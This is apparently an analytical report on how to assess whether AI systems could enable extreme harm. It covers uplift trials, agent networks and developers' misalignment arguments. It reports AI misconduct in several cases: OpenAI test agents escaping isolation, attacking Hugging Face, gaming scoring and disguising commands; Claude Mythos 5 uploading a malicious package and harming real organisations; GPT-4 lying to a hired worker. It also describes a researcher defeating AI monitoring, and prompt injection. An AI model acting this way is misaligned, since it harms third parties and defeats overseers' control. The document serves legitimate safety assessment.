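The AI systems in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have overcome some of the obstacles. Participants had particular trouble choosing DNA fragments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing such fragments, and at automating laboratory work. AISI says that in its internal studies novices with AI have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely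 to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. AISI has not published the details, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the AI systems, the tasks or the participants.

In cybersecurity, a reassuring result can quickly go out of date. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half of the participants could use AI systems from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each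 attack.

That trial ended in January 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step attack without human help. The two tests used different attacks, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, anyone who concluded from the trial that AI adds little to whole attacks would have been wrong about the next generation of systems.

Biology will probably change more slowly, because better software doesn't improve people's manual skills or give them more materials. The trial also didn't include people who already have laboratory skills, and the effect may differ for them. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers reported using AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. The project required experts, specially adapted AI systems and extensive laboratory testing, which suggests that AI may soon help a good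 laboratory more than it helps a novice.

New laboratory evidence is arriving slowly. Reflection, an AI developer, tested whether its Beam system helped novices write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus than an existing system, Kimi K3, did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the study was small, that its results were not statistically significant, and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. In November 2026 the company was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable systems.

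Expert predictions are not a good substitute for such trials. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high. Even a large effect in a future trial might not increase the danger equally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

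### Reliability over many steps

A system that can do every part of a long task can also fail the whole task, because it has to get the parts right together. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that differed slightly in wording or detail, making 136 groups. The researchers asked 18 AI systems each question six times.

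The five best systems answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a system had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in total, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. The stricter test also widened the gaps between systems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the best system, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

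However, a system is more likely to succeed repeatedly if its errors are concentrated on a few questions than if they are random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. With random errors, it would have answered the same question correctly 16 times in a row about 70 per cent of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4 per cent of the time, because it nearly always got a few questions wrong and nearly always got the rest right. Across all 18 systems, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a system never answered correctly and half from occasional slips.

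An assessor who multiplies average scores could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often a system would complete a harmful plan. The system may succeed more often than estimated if the plan avoids its persistent weaknesses, but it will nearly always fail if even one essential step depends on something it is persistently bad at.

These figures don't measure how reliably AI systems would carry out an attack. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one system had got wrong, and gave the systems no tools for checking their answers. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, but many cyberattacks require little vision. Individuals working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly.

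Small differences in reliability can still have a large effect on a long attack. Suppose the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack were equally hard and a system had only one try at each. It would need to succeed at 98.4 per cent of steps to complete the attack 6 times in 10, as Mythos Preview did, and at 96.3 per cent to complete it 3 times in 10, as GPT-5.5 did. A test of single steps could easily miss this difference. In practice, the steps vary in difficulty, and a system can often try again after a mistake.

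Whether an AI system can try again after failing depends on the ingredient. Attackers looking for a way into a payment system may be able to fail many times with little consequence, so the assessor should ask whether the AI system ever succeeds. By that standard, the best systems in *Humanity's First Exam* were nearly perfect, with at least one correct answer in practically every group of questions. When the system has to stay unnoticed, a single mistake may alert the defenders, so the assessor should ask how often it succeeds on every attempt.

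### Single-step and end-to-end tests

Single-step tests need far fewer resources than end-to-end tests. AISI has two sets of more than 280 questions each, on biology and chemistry, which it can give to every new system and mark automatically. The laboratory trial required 153 paid participants, eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and its results came out about six months after it ended. End-to-end tests on computers need fewer resources than the trial but still take a lot of computing. AISI limits a system to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems read and write, in its narrow cyber tasks. It allows up to 100 million on the cyber ranges and finds that performance would probably still improve with more.

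High costs lead to small samples. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. This result shows that a system can complete the attack, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it would.

End-to-end tests are also harder to run safely. Researchers cannot responsibly test a plan for a biological weapon by making the weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, which may be easier or harder to make than the real thing. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and should not try to. In cybersecurity, the test can get out of control, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In 2026, agents in a routine AISI cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations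 and says more work remains.

If a system fails at an essential step even with good tools and plenty of computing, it can't complete that route unless it gets what it lacks from somewhere else. Passing a separate test of every step is less conclusive, because the system must also be able to join the steps. In 2025, AISI found that AI systems could retrieve the parts of a DNA design from online databases but struggled to complete the design, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

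In end-to-end tests, success is more informative than failure. If a system completes the whole chain even once, it has all the abilities the chain requires, at least under the conditions of the test. After a failure, it may be unclear whether the system lacked several abilities or met one small obstacle that a human helper could have removed in a minute.

Assessors can learn more from failures by recording how far each attempt got. Hong and colleagues did this with their 22 laboratory steps, and AISI does it with the 32 steps of its simulated attack. If most attempts stop at the same step, that step is a bottleneck.

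It therefore makes sense to start with single-step tests and run an end-to-end test only when a system passes most of them. If the end-to-end test reveals a bottleneck, assessors can test each new system on that step alone. They would still need to repeat the end-to-end test occasionally, since a new system might complete the task without that step.

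## Finding who else could supply what the system lacks

A failed test shows that an AI system lacks something, but this blocks a route to harm only if nobody else can supply what is missing. Suppose a system could break into a national payment network, hide there and plan for weeks, but knew too little about payment systems to halt payments for a month. One former employee of a payment company could supply that knowledge. The assessor therefore checks whether each thing the system failed to provide could come from the user, accomplices, hired workers, other AI systems or even the target itself.

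### The user and willing accomplices

The user's own skills are the easiest to add, because the user doesn't have to find, pay or trust anyone else. Users can do steps that the system can't, and correct its mistakes on steps that it can almost do. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, an experienced biologist would probably have caught many of the incorrect DNA sequences that the AI systems suggested. Tests with novices alone may therefore understate how useful a system would be to someone with relevant training.

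Assessors can measure how much human help a system needs. When the system fails an end-to-end test, a specialist can remove the obstacle that stopped it and let it continue. If it then finishes, it lacked only that help, which might take an expert a minute or several weeks to provide. Recording who helped and for how long is more useful than recording only that the system failed, because assessors can compare that help with the expertise and time available to each kind of actor.

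Accomplices can provide money, access, skill and extra hands. Because they know the aim, they can use their own judgement when a plan goes wrong, but they can also refuse, quarrel with the others or go to the police. If each accomplice independently has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plan, it stays secret about 90 per cent of the time with two accomplices and about 36 per cent of the time with twenty (0.95^20). These figures are invented, but they show why an AI system that replaces accomplices could be dangerous even if it worked no better than they did. A system that did the work of eighteen of the twenty would remove the risk of exposure from those eighteen people, though it would add another risk because the developer may monitor how people use the system.

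Skilled accomplices don't guarantee success either, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed.

### Hired workers who don't know the purpose

A person or an AI system can reduce the risk of informers by hiring people for small tasks without telling them what the tasks are for. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of GPT-4 before its release by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. With some help from researchers, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

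Agents can now hire people more directly. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) studied RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. An agent can post a job, choose workers and pay them through the site. Within two weeks, RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 publicly visible job listings.

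Of these listings, 99 (32.7 per cent) came through programmatic channels, which let software post jobs without anyone filling in a form. Autonomous AI systems may have posted more or fewer than that, because a person can use the same channels and software can post through the ordinary website, where it looks like a person. The timing suggests a lot of automation, since one account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Workers had almost no way to tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings.

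The median price was $25 per worker, and 37.5 per cent of listings offered less than $10. Many of the jobs were harmless or merely odd. One account, connected through the channel for AI agents, posted a job that involved standing at a particular door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Other jobs were plainly abusive, such as creating email accounts in bulk or impersonating somebody in job interviews. The paper gives totals of about 35 abusive listings across its categories and 51 in its test of screening rules, or between 12 and 17 per cent of the sample.

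Some tasks would look innocent to the person doing them. In one group of seven listings, an automated system paid people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and report facts like its opening hours. The caller cannot tell whether the answer will go into a visitor guide or a plan for a burglary.

Mehta and Deshkumar describe three kinds of adversary who could use such a site, and the evidence for them differs greatly:

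- **A malicious person who automates the hiring.** The researchers observed this directly, for example in the listings for bulk accounts.
- **An AI agent that hires people in ways its owner did not expect.** The evidence is only suggestive. An account with the name of a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, but a person may have been directing it.
- **An AI agent that an attacker has hijacked.** The attacker would hide instructions in text that the agent reads, a trick called prompt injection. The researchers found no case of this and treat it as a theoretical possibility.

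Few of these offers led to a recorded hire. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, so the 303 listings had places for 12,049. Almost certainly 295 of those places, or 2.4 per cent, were filled, though one table in the paper gives a rate of 0.8 per cent. The paper states that 295 is the number of listings that had filled at least some of their places, which would be 97.4 per cent of all listings. But its own breakdown shows 168 listings still open and 50 cancelled, which leaves only 85.

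A shortage of willing workers doesn't explain this, because the median listing attracted 29 applications. The site was only two weeks old, and many of the empty places came from a few listings that asked for hundreds of workers. The records may also miss some of the work. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 show no places filled. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. So posters can sometimes get small tasks done without a recorded hire. The study shows that willing labour is cheap and plentiful, but it doesn't show that an AI agent could depend on it.

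The study also provides little evidence about extreme harm. Hired workers could supply accounts, phone calls and errands for the payment attack. They would be much less useful as a source of expert knowledge about the payment system, because an expert would probably wonder what the questions were for. Dividing the work into pieces that conceal its purpose also takes expertise, so someone who lacks the knowledge may be unable to buy it this way. The evidence on physical work is limited too, since only 14 of the 303 listings required a worker to be at a particular place.

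Criminals hired freelancers long before AI agents could. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse. Software can now do the hiring, at any hour and in many countries at once. Websites can make this harder by screening listings. Seven simple rules picked out 52 of the RentAHuman listings, and only one of those was harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if posters changed their wording.

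### When the target supplies the missing piece

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, an enormous theft but well short of extreme harm. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Binance, the hackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and identifies the interviewee as a software engineer.

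People carried out most of the attack. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* in November 2026 that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers may still have used AI to prepare those steps. The public account comes largely from Binance, so outsiders can't easily judge how much each step contributed.

An assessor who listed only what the attackers and their own AI systems could do would have missed one of the ingredients. A company's internal AI tool may be less capable than the best public systems, but unlike them, it often has permission to use the company's data and software. Attackers who take control of the tool gain those permissions. For the payment attack, the assessor would need to ask which AI tools banks and payment companies use and what those tools can access. An AI developer can't find this out for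 every possible target, so the companies that install such tools have to do part of the assessment.

### Combining AI systems with different skills

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can sometimes cause harm by combining AI models that are each safe on their own. An assessor who has tested one system therefore also needs to know what other systems could add to it.

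*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a worked example of how much a combination can add. The paper is about how companies form, and the specialists in the example are people, but its definitions also cover AI systems and teams that mix the two. The work requires coding and writing. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. If a team's average skills are a at coding and b at writing, its competence is their harmonic mean, 2/(1/a + 1/b).

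The harmonic mean stays close to the weaker skill. A coder or a writer working alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 at each skill, so the pair scores 5. Someone who tested the two specialists separately might have ranked both below a generalist with a skill of 3 at everything, even though the pair scores higher than the generalist.

The gain depends on adding the missing skill. A second coder would have left the first coder's score at 1.8. Adding two more writers to the balanced pair would lower its score to 4.2, because the group would average 3 at coding and 7 at writing.

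Averaging suits a company in which everyone shares the work better than it suits an attack. If each step of an attack goes to whoever does it best, the pair could have a skill of 9 at both coding and writing, so the average understates what they can do. On the other hand, everyone in the example has at least a little of each skill, so every team produces something, while an attack can lack an essential ingredient altogether.

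The example also includes coordinators, who are bad at both coding and writing but good at helping others work together. A coordinator scores 1 alone, the lowest score of anyone. But when two coordinators join twelve specialists, total output rises from 165.3 to 182.0, about 8 units per coordinator, compared with the little over 2 that a coordinator would produce working alone. An AI system could likewise do badly on every test of a dangerous skill and still make a group more dangerous, if it were good at dividing up work and passing on information.

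Coordination also determines how large a group can usefully become. In the example, the best team size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the team's average skill at coordination. That gives 6 when c is 0.75 and 34 when c is 0.95. Once c passes 1, a larger team always produces more per member. Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but the formula shows why a modest improvement in coordination could matter a lot for large groups of AI agents.

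Today's agents still coordinate poorly, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. In one set of tests, agent teams failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or checked it badly. In other research, adding agents reduced performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70 per cent, and uncoordinated groups magnified early errors by up to 17.2 times. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

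These results are a good reason not to assume that two systems together have all the abilities of both. But most of the figures date from 2025, and a team's failure rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often each member fails alone. A team that fails 60 per cent of the time still adds to the danger if its members would always fail separately. The losses on sequential planning also suggest that extra agents are likely to help more with work that divides cleanly, such as searching many programs for flaws, than with work in which each step depends on the one before.

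### Abilities that belong to a network

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, that this level of ability may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills and tools.

One example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent takes charge and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, and a fourth, which can run code, analyses the trends. The agent in charge then writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone. Each agent's contribution includes access to a tool, so two copies of the same AI model can complement each other if they have different permissions.

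Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow because businesses often prefer a cheap specialised agent to an expensive general one, and because shared technical standards make it easier for agents to find one another and exchange work. Agents may also hire people for narrow or physical tasks, and RentAHuman is an early example of a website for this. A network that includes people would still count as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and directed the work.

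The hypothesis is a prediction, and progress since 2025 has weakened one of the arguments for it. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing cyber tasks of eight hours or more. As single systems improve, they need fewer capabilities from others in a network. But even very capable systems will still differ in their tools, data and permissions.

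An assessor can take the risk seriously without accepting the whole hypothesis, because a network would need only five ingredients to carry out the payment attack, far less than the nearly full range of human skills it would need to count as AGI.

A network could also gain a dangerous ability without anyone noticing. Developers test the systems they make, but a network may contain agents from many companies and have nobody responsible for testing it as a whole. The ability could emerge gradually as agents with new skills join, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can complete alone.

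*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect sudden changes. In its model, agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Without coordination, each agent goes ahead half the time and they average 2.5, so they gain by settling into different roles. They infer those roles from noisy signals about one another's past behaviour.

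Lasting roles emerge when the product of four factors exceeds 1: how long an agent's reputation persists, how well agents interpret the signals, how well the system for pairing and communication works, and how strong the group's conventions about roles are. If the product is 0.8, improving pairing and communication by 30 per cent raises it to 1.04, and the agents begin to keep stable roles although none of them has changed. Tests of individual agents would not detect the shift. Agents below a minimum level of ability can't sustain roles, however well organised they are.

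The result is purely theoretical. Better coordination in the model raises the average payoff from 2.5 to 4 but gives the group no new skill, so applying the result to dangerous capabilities requires a further inference. Puelma Touzel also warns that real AI agents may not behave like the simplified ones in the model. Still, the result is a reason to repeat tests when a company changes how its agents communicate, as well as when it introduces a new AI model.

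### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The best evidence of what a large group of agents can do comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cyber skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how OpenAI would score the test.

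The group organised itself quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that started the board soon handed its notes to a second agent with a much larger computing budget, which then directed hundreds of others. That second agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work traceable to the second agent.

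Other agents took on narrower roles. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own results but would inform the rest. During the attack, coordinators assigned agents to separate areas of work, which the agents called lanes. The agents also developed rules for shared work, under which an agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan.

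These rules sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner was not responding, another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked it. But another agent proposed a riskier step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Agents also overwrote one another's work, and one accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody wanted.

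METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is an experiment on the scoring, which a lone agent could not have run, however capable it was, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and could not observe what happened afterwards. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the message board after they had stopped, where the others could use it.

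Large numbers also help with discovery, because only one member of the group needs to succeed. If each agent had a 1 per cent chance of making a particular discovery, the chance that at least one of 300 agents would make it would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). That chance would be lower if the agents tended to make the same mistakes. In the attack, one agent found working login details and shared them. The next day, a different agent gained much deeper access to Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others built on that.

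About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They differed mainly in their discoveries, tasks and remaining budgets, and did not have complementary specialist skills as the coder and the writer did. An assessor should therefore ask what many copies of a system could do together, even if no other system is available to fill its gaps.

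The group wasted much of its effort. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed that OpenAI would check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which according to METR did not exist, and sharing information spread the false belief along with the useful discoveries. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring.

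Imas and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how groups of agents go wrong. It also matters for assessing danger, because the group broke into another company even though it failed at its goal. Poor coordination makes a group less likely to achieve its goal, but the group can still do serious damage while trying.

METR's conclusions about teamwork are less certain than its counts. It did not test how far a lone agent would have got, and it acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped them. It relied heavily on other AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and warns that these readers may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Early on 12 July, many of the most important agents suddenly stopped, so nobody knows what the group would have achieved with more time.

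The conditions were also unusual, since few people could run tens of thousands of agents for several days, and an ordinary customer's agents don't share OpenAI's internal software. The incident is therefore strong evidence about what AI developers and other organisations with very large computing budgets need to guard against, but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with a subscription.

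### Judging whether an ingredient is obtainable

It is always possible to imagine someone who could supply a missing ingredient. If the assessor counted every such possibility, almost any system would appear sufficient for almost any harm. Five questions help to separate realistic sources from imaginary ones:

- **Price.** Can this actor afford it? Creating a hundred accounts at $12 each would cost $1,200, which is within reach of most criminals. Large groups of agents can cost far more. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days just to investigate the Hugging Face attack.
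- **Skill.** Does the actor know enough to ask for the right thing and recognise a bad result?
- **Secrecy.** Would the supplier learn the purpose, and could the supplier report it? This applies to AI companies as well as people. Spreading requests across several companies' systems leaves each company with less to notice.
- **Reliability.** Would the ingredient arrive on time and work? A delay hardly matters to someone collecting accounts over several months, but it could ruin a plan that needs fifty people to act in the same hour.
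- **Coordination.** Who would fit the pieces together? A source that provides one complete ingredient is easier to use than ten sources that each provide a fragment.

The answers depend on the actor. The table applies the questions to a criminal organisation that has everything it needs for the payment attack except knowledge of the payment system. The entries are judgements about an invented case.

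| Source | Price | Skill needed to use it | Secrecy | Reliability | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing insider | High | Low | One more person who could talk | Good if loyal | Easy |
| Hired workers | Low | High, to divide up the questions | Good only if the questions reveal nothing | Poor | Hard |
| Another AI system | Low | Moderate, to notice errors | The developer may be watching | Can be checked in advance | Moderate |
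| The target's own AI tool | Low once inside | High | Poor if the company monitors it | Uncertain | Moderate |

The assessor shouldn't average the answers, because one bad answer can be enough to rule a source out. Hired workers are cheap, for example, but their low price doesn't help if the organisation can't divide the questions among them without revealing the plan. The assessor can treat the ingredient as available if even one source does acceptably on all five questions.

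In this case, the willing insider and the other AI system both look realistic. The assessor can test the other AI system by giving it questions about payment systems and having an expert mark the answers. The insider is harder to assess, but court records and bank investigators could show how often employees have helped criminals.

It may also be hard to combine ingredients that are easy to get separately. A group that needs an insider, a second AI system and fifty hired workers has to keep all of them secret and working at the same time. After considering each ingredient separately, the assessor should therefore consider coordination again for the whole plan.

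These judgements go out of date faster than most test results. RentAHuman did not exist in January 2026, but within two weeks of opening it reported hundreds of thousands of registered workers. A new marketplace, a cheaper AI system or a better way for agents to communicate can make an ingredient available without any change to the tested system. If assessors record why they ruled out each source, such as "too expensive" or "the supplier would learn the purpose", later assessors can check whether those reasons still hold.

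## Identifying where the harmful aim could come from

Skills, money and access cause harm only when a person or an AI system uses them for a harmful end. In the payment attack, a criminal could decide to stop card payments for a month and use an AI system to do it. An AI system could also stop them without anyone asking, because doing so served a goal it had picked up in training. Both attacks would need the same skill at breaking in, hiding and planning, so an assessor can't tell from tests of those skills which one to expect.

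Talking about an AI system's aims can mislead people. Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that the word "rogue" treats software as human and obscures important issues. But an assessor doesn't have to decide whether a system wants anything, only what ends its actions serve and whether the people who built and use it intended those ends.

### Misuse and misalignment compared

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
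|---|---|---|
| Who holds the aim | A user, or someone who steals or hijacks the system | The system |
| Capabilities that matter most | Whatever the person lacks, such as cyber-offence or knowledge of weapons | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation |
| Access needed | An account, or a copy of the system | Tools and permissions, especially inside the developer's own company |
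| Useful evidence | Uplift studies, and records of what users attempt | Tests of propensity, past incidents, and study of how the developer trained the system |
| Main safeguards | Refusing dangerous requests, and checking who the users are | Better training, fewer permissions, and human approval for risky actions |

The capabilities needed differ because a person who misuses a system supplies the aim and can also tell a test from a real target, restart the system when it gets stuck, and pay for its computers. A misaligned system would have to do these things itself, which takes situational awareness, long-horizon planning and self-proliferation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also examined narrower skills, including reasoning that people can't read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

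Restricting access to a system reduces the risk of misuse but may not reduce the risk from misalignment. Keeping the system inside the company removes most of the people who might misuse it. But a developer's own agents may write its software and help train later systems, so a misaligned agent could do more damage there than in a customer's hands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges catastrophic harm from misalignment to be more likely in internal use than in outside use. An assessor who starts work only when a system is about to go on sale would miss much of the risk from internal use.

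A developer can also improve a system's alignment and still end up with more risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if a new system misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles.

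### When a person and a system both play a part

Many cases don't fit neatly into either column. To sort them, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened if every person involved had meant well, and whether it would have happened if the system had done only what its developers and legitimate users intended.

**A person sets a harmless goal and the system chooses harmful means.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking skill in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In its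 written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the setting a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic edited the test record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

AISI saw similar behaviour in a separate test, for which it had deliberately provided internet access. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

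Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The people running the tests meant no harm, so these are cases of misalignment. The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the tasks called for hacking and the models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

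The attack on Hugging Face belongs with these cases, because the agents' main motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal answers. METR found that many of them had been given impossible tasks, and that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

Conclusions about motive are uncertain because they depend heavily on what agents write while they work. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation but acted as if it knew otherwise. In about 7 per cent of the OpenAI records that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

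A narrow goal usually limits the damage. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to keep a country's card payments down for a month. But the harm from some methods can spread well beyond the task. For example, a malicious package in a public repository could affect anyone who installs it.

**An outsider hijacks a well-behaved agent.** Suppose a payment company has an agent that reads invoices and can change the company's network settings. An attacker hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent follows them and halts payments. Stopping the attacker or making the agent obey only its owner could have prevented the harm. The agent would have passed alignment tests with honest users, so the assessor also has to test it with hostile documents. Even without improving the agent, the company could reduce the danger by not letting an agent that reads outsiders' documents change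 the network.

**A person deliberately builds a system with harmful goals.** If the developer wants the harm, this is misuse, because the system is doing what its developer intended. If an employee secretly trains a company's system to pursue a harmful goal, the system is misaligned from the company's point of view, even though a person chose the goal. Checks on who can alter the training might stop the employee, but checks on users would not. The system might also keep pursuing the goal after the employee has left or had second thoughts.

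Harm can come from more than one source at once. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that people who gained unauthorised access to Mythos could cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some AI agents helped users commit fraud and others covertly changed code. Agents also mislabelled records to influence later events. If a developer trained new systems on such labels, one system's tendencies could spread to its successors.

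### How Anthropic argues that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows in detail how a developer can argue that a capable system probably won't supply a harmful aim. The argument covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2.

Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. Four involve the model's work on AI. It might hold back effort on safety research, sabotage particular projects, hide flaws in code to help later models, or corrupt those models' training data. In the other four, the model might copy itself to outside computers, keep running undetected inside Anthropic, interfere with other AI developers' work, or interfere with government decisions.

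The next step in the argument is to divide misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, which Anthropic has already seen; unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across most situations; and unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. The risk from each kind is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

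The table gives the main claims in shortened form, with the kind of evidence that each one mostly needs.

| Anthropic's claim | What it mostly rests on |
|---|---|
| Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Propensity |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Propensity and capability |
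| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm, though less surely if unknown misalignment is pervasive | Safeguards |
| The eight routes cover the danger well enough | Completeness of the list |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | The skills and motives of people |

Covert capabilities are the skills a model would need to deliberately undermine oversight without getting caught. The first claim matters most because much of the evidence for the others is that Anthropic looked for things and did not find them. Finding no severe misalignment is reassuring only if a misaligned model could not have hidden it. If the first claim is wrong, several of the others weaken too.

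Some independent evidence supports the first claim. For a June progress report (METR, 2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model and trying to defeat the company's monitoring. The researcher succeeded with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that defeating the monitoring would be very hard for current models. That conclusion might not hold for a model that could plan without writing anything down.

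For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models have misbehaved while trying too hard to complete their tasks, not while working towards a catastrophe. The incidents with Mythos 5 broadly fit this. However, Anthropic published the report ten days after AISI disclosed its incident, before reviewing the records of that test, so the claim didn't take account of some of the most relevant evidence.

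Anthropic has four arguments against unknown pervasive misalignment:

- Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, didn't show any.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see.
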